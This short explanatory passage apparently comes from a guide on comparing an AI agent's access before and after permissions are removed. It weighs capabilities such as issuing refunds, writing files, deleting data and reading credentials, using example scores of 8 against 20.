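This covers a common case, that of an owner comparing an agent before and after removing some of its access. It does not rank A and B, because each can do something the other cannot. Both can read data and send it out, so those entries cancel. B has the greater reach unless issuing refunds is worse than writing files, deleting data and reading credentials combined. Here refunds count for 8 and the other three total 20, but a company whose agent can refund any amount without approval might reasonably decide that refunds are worse.
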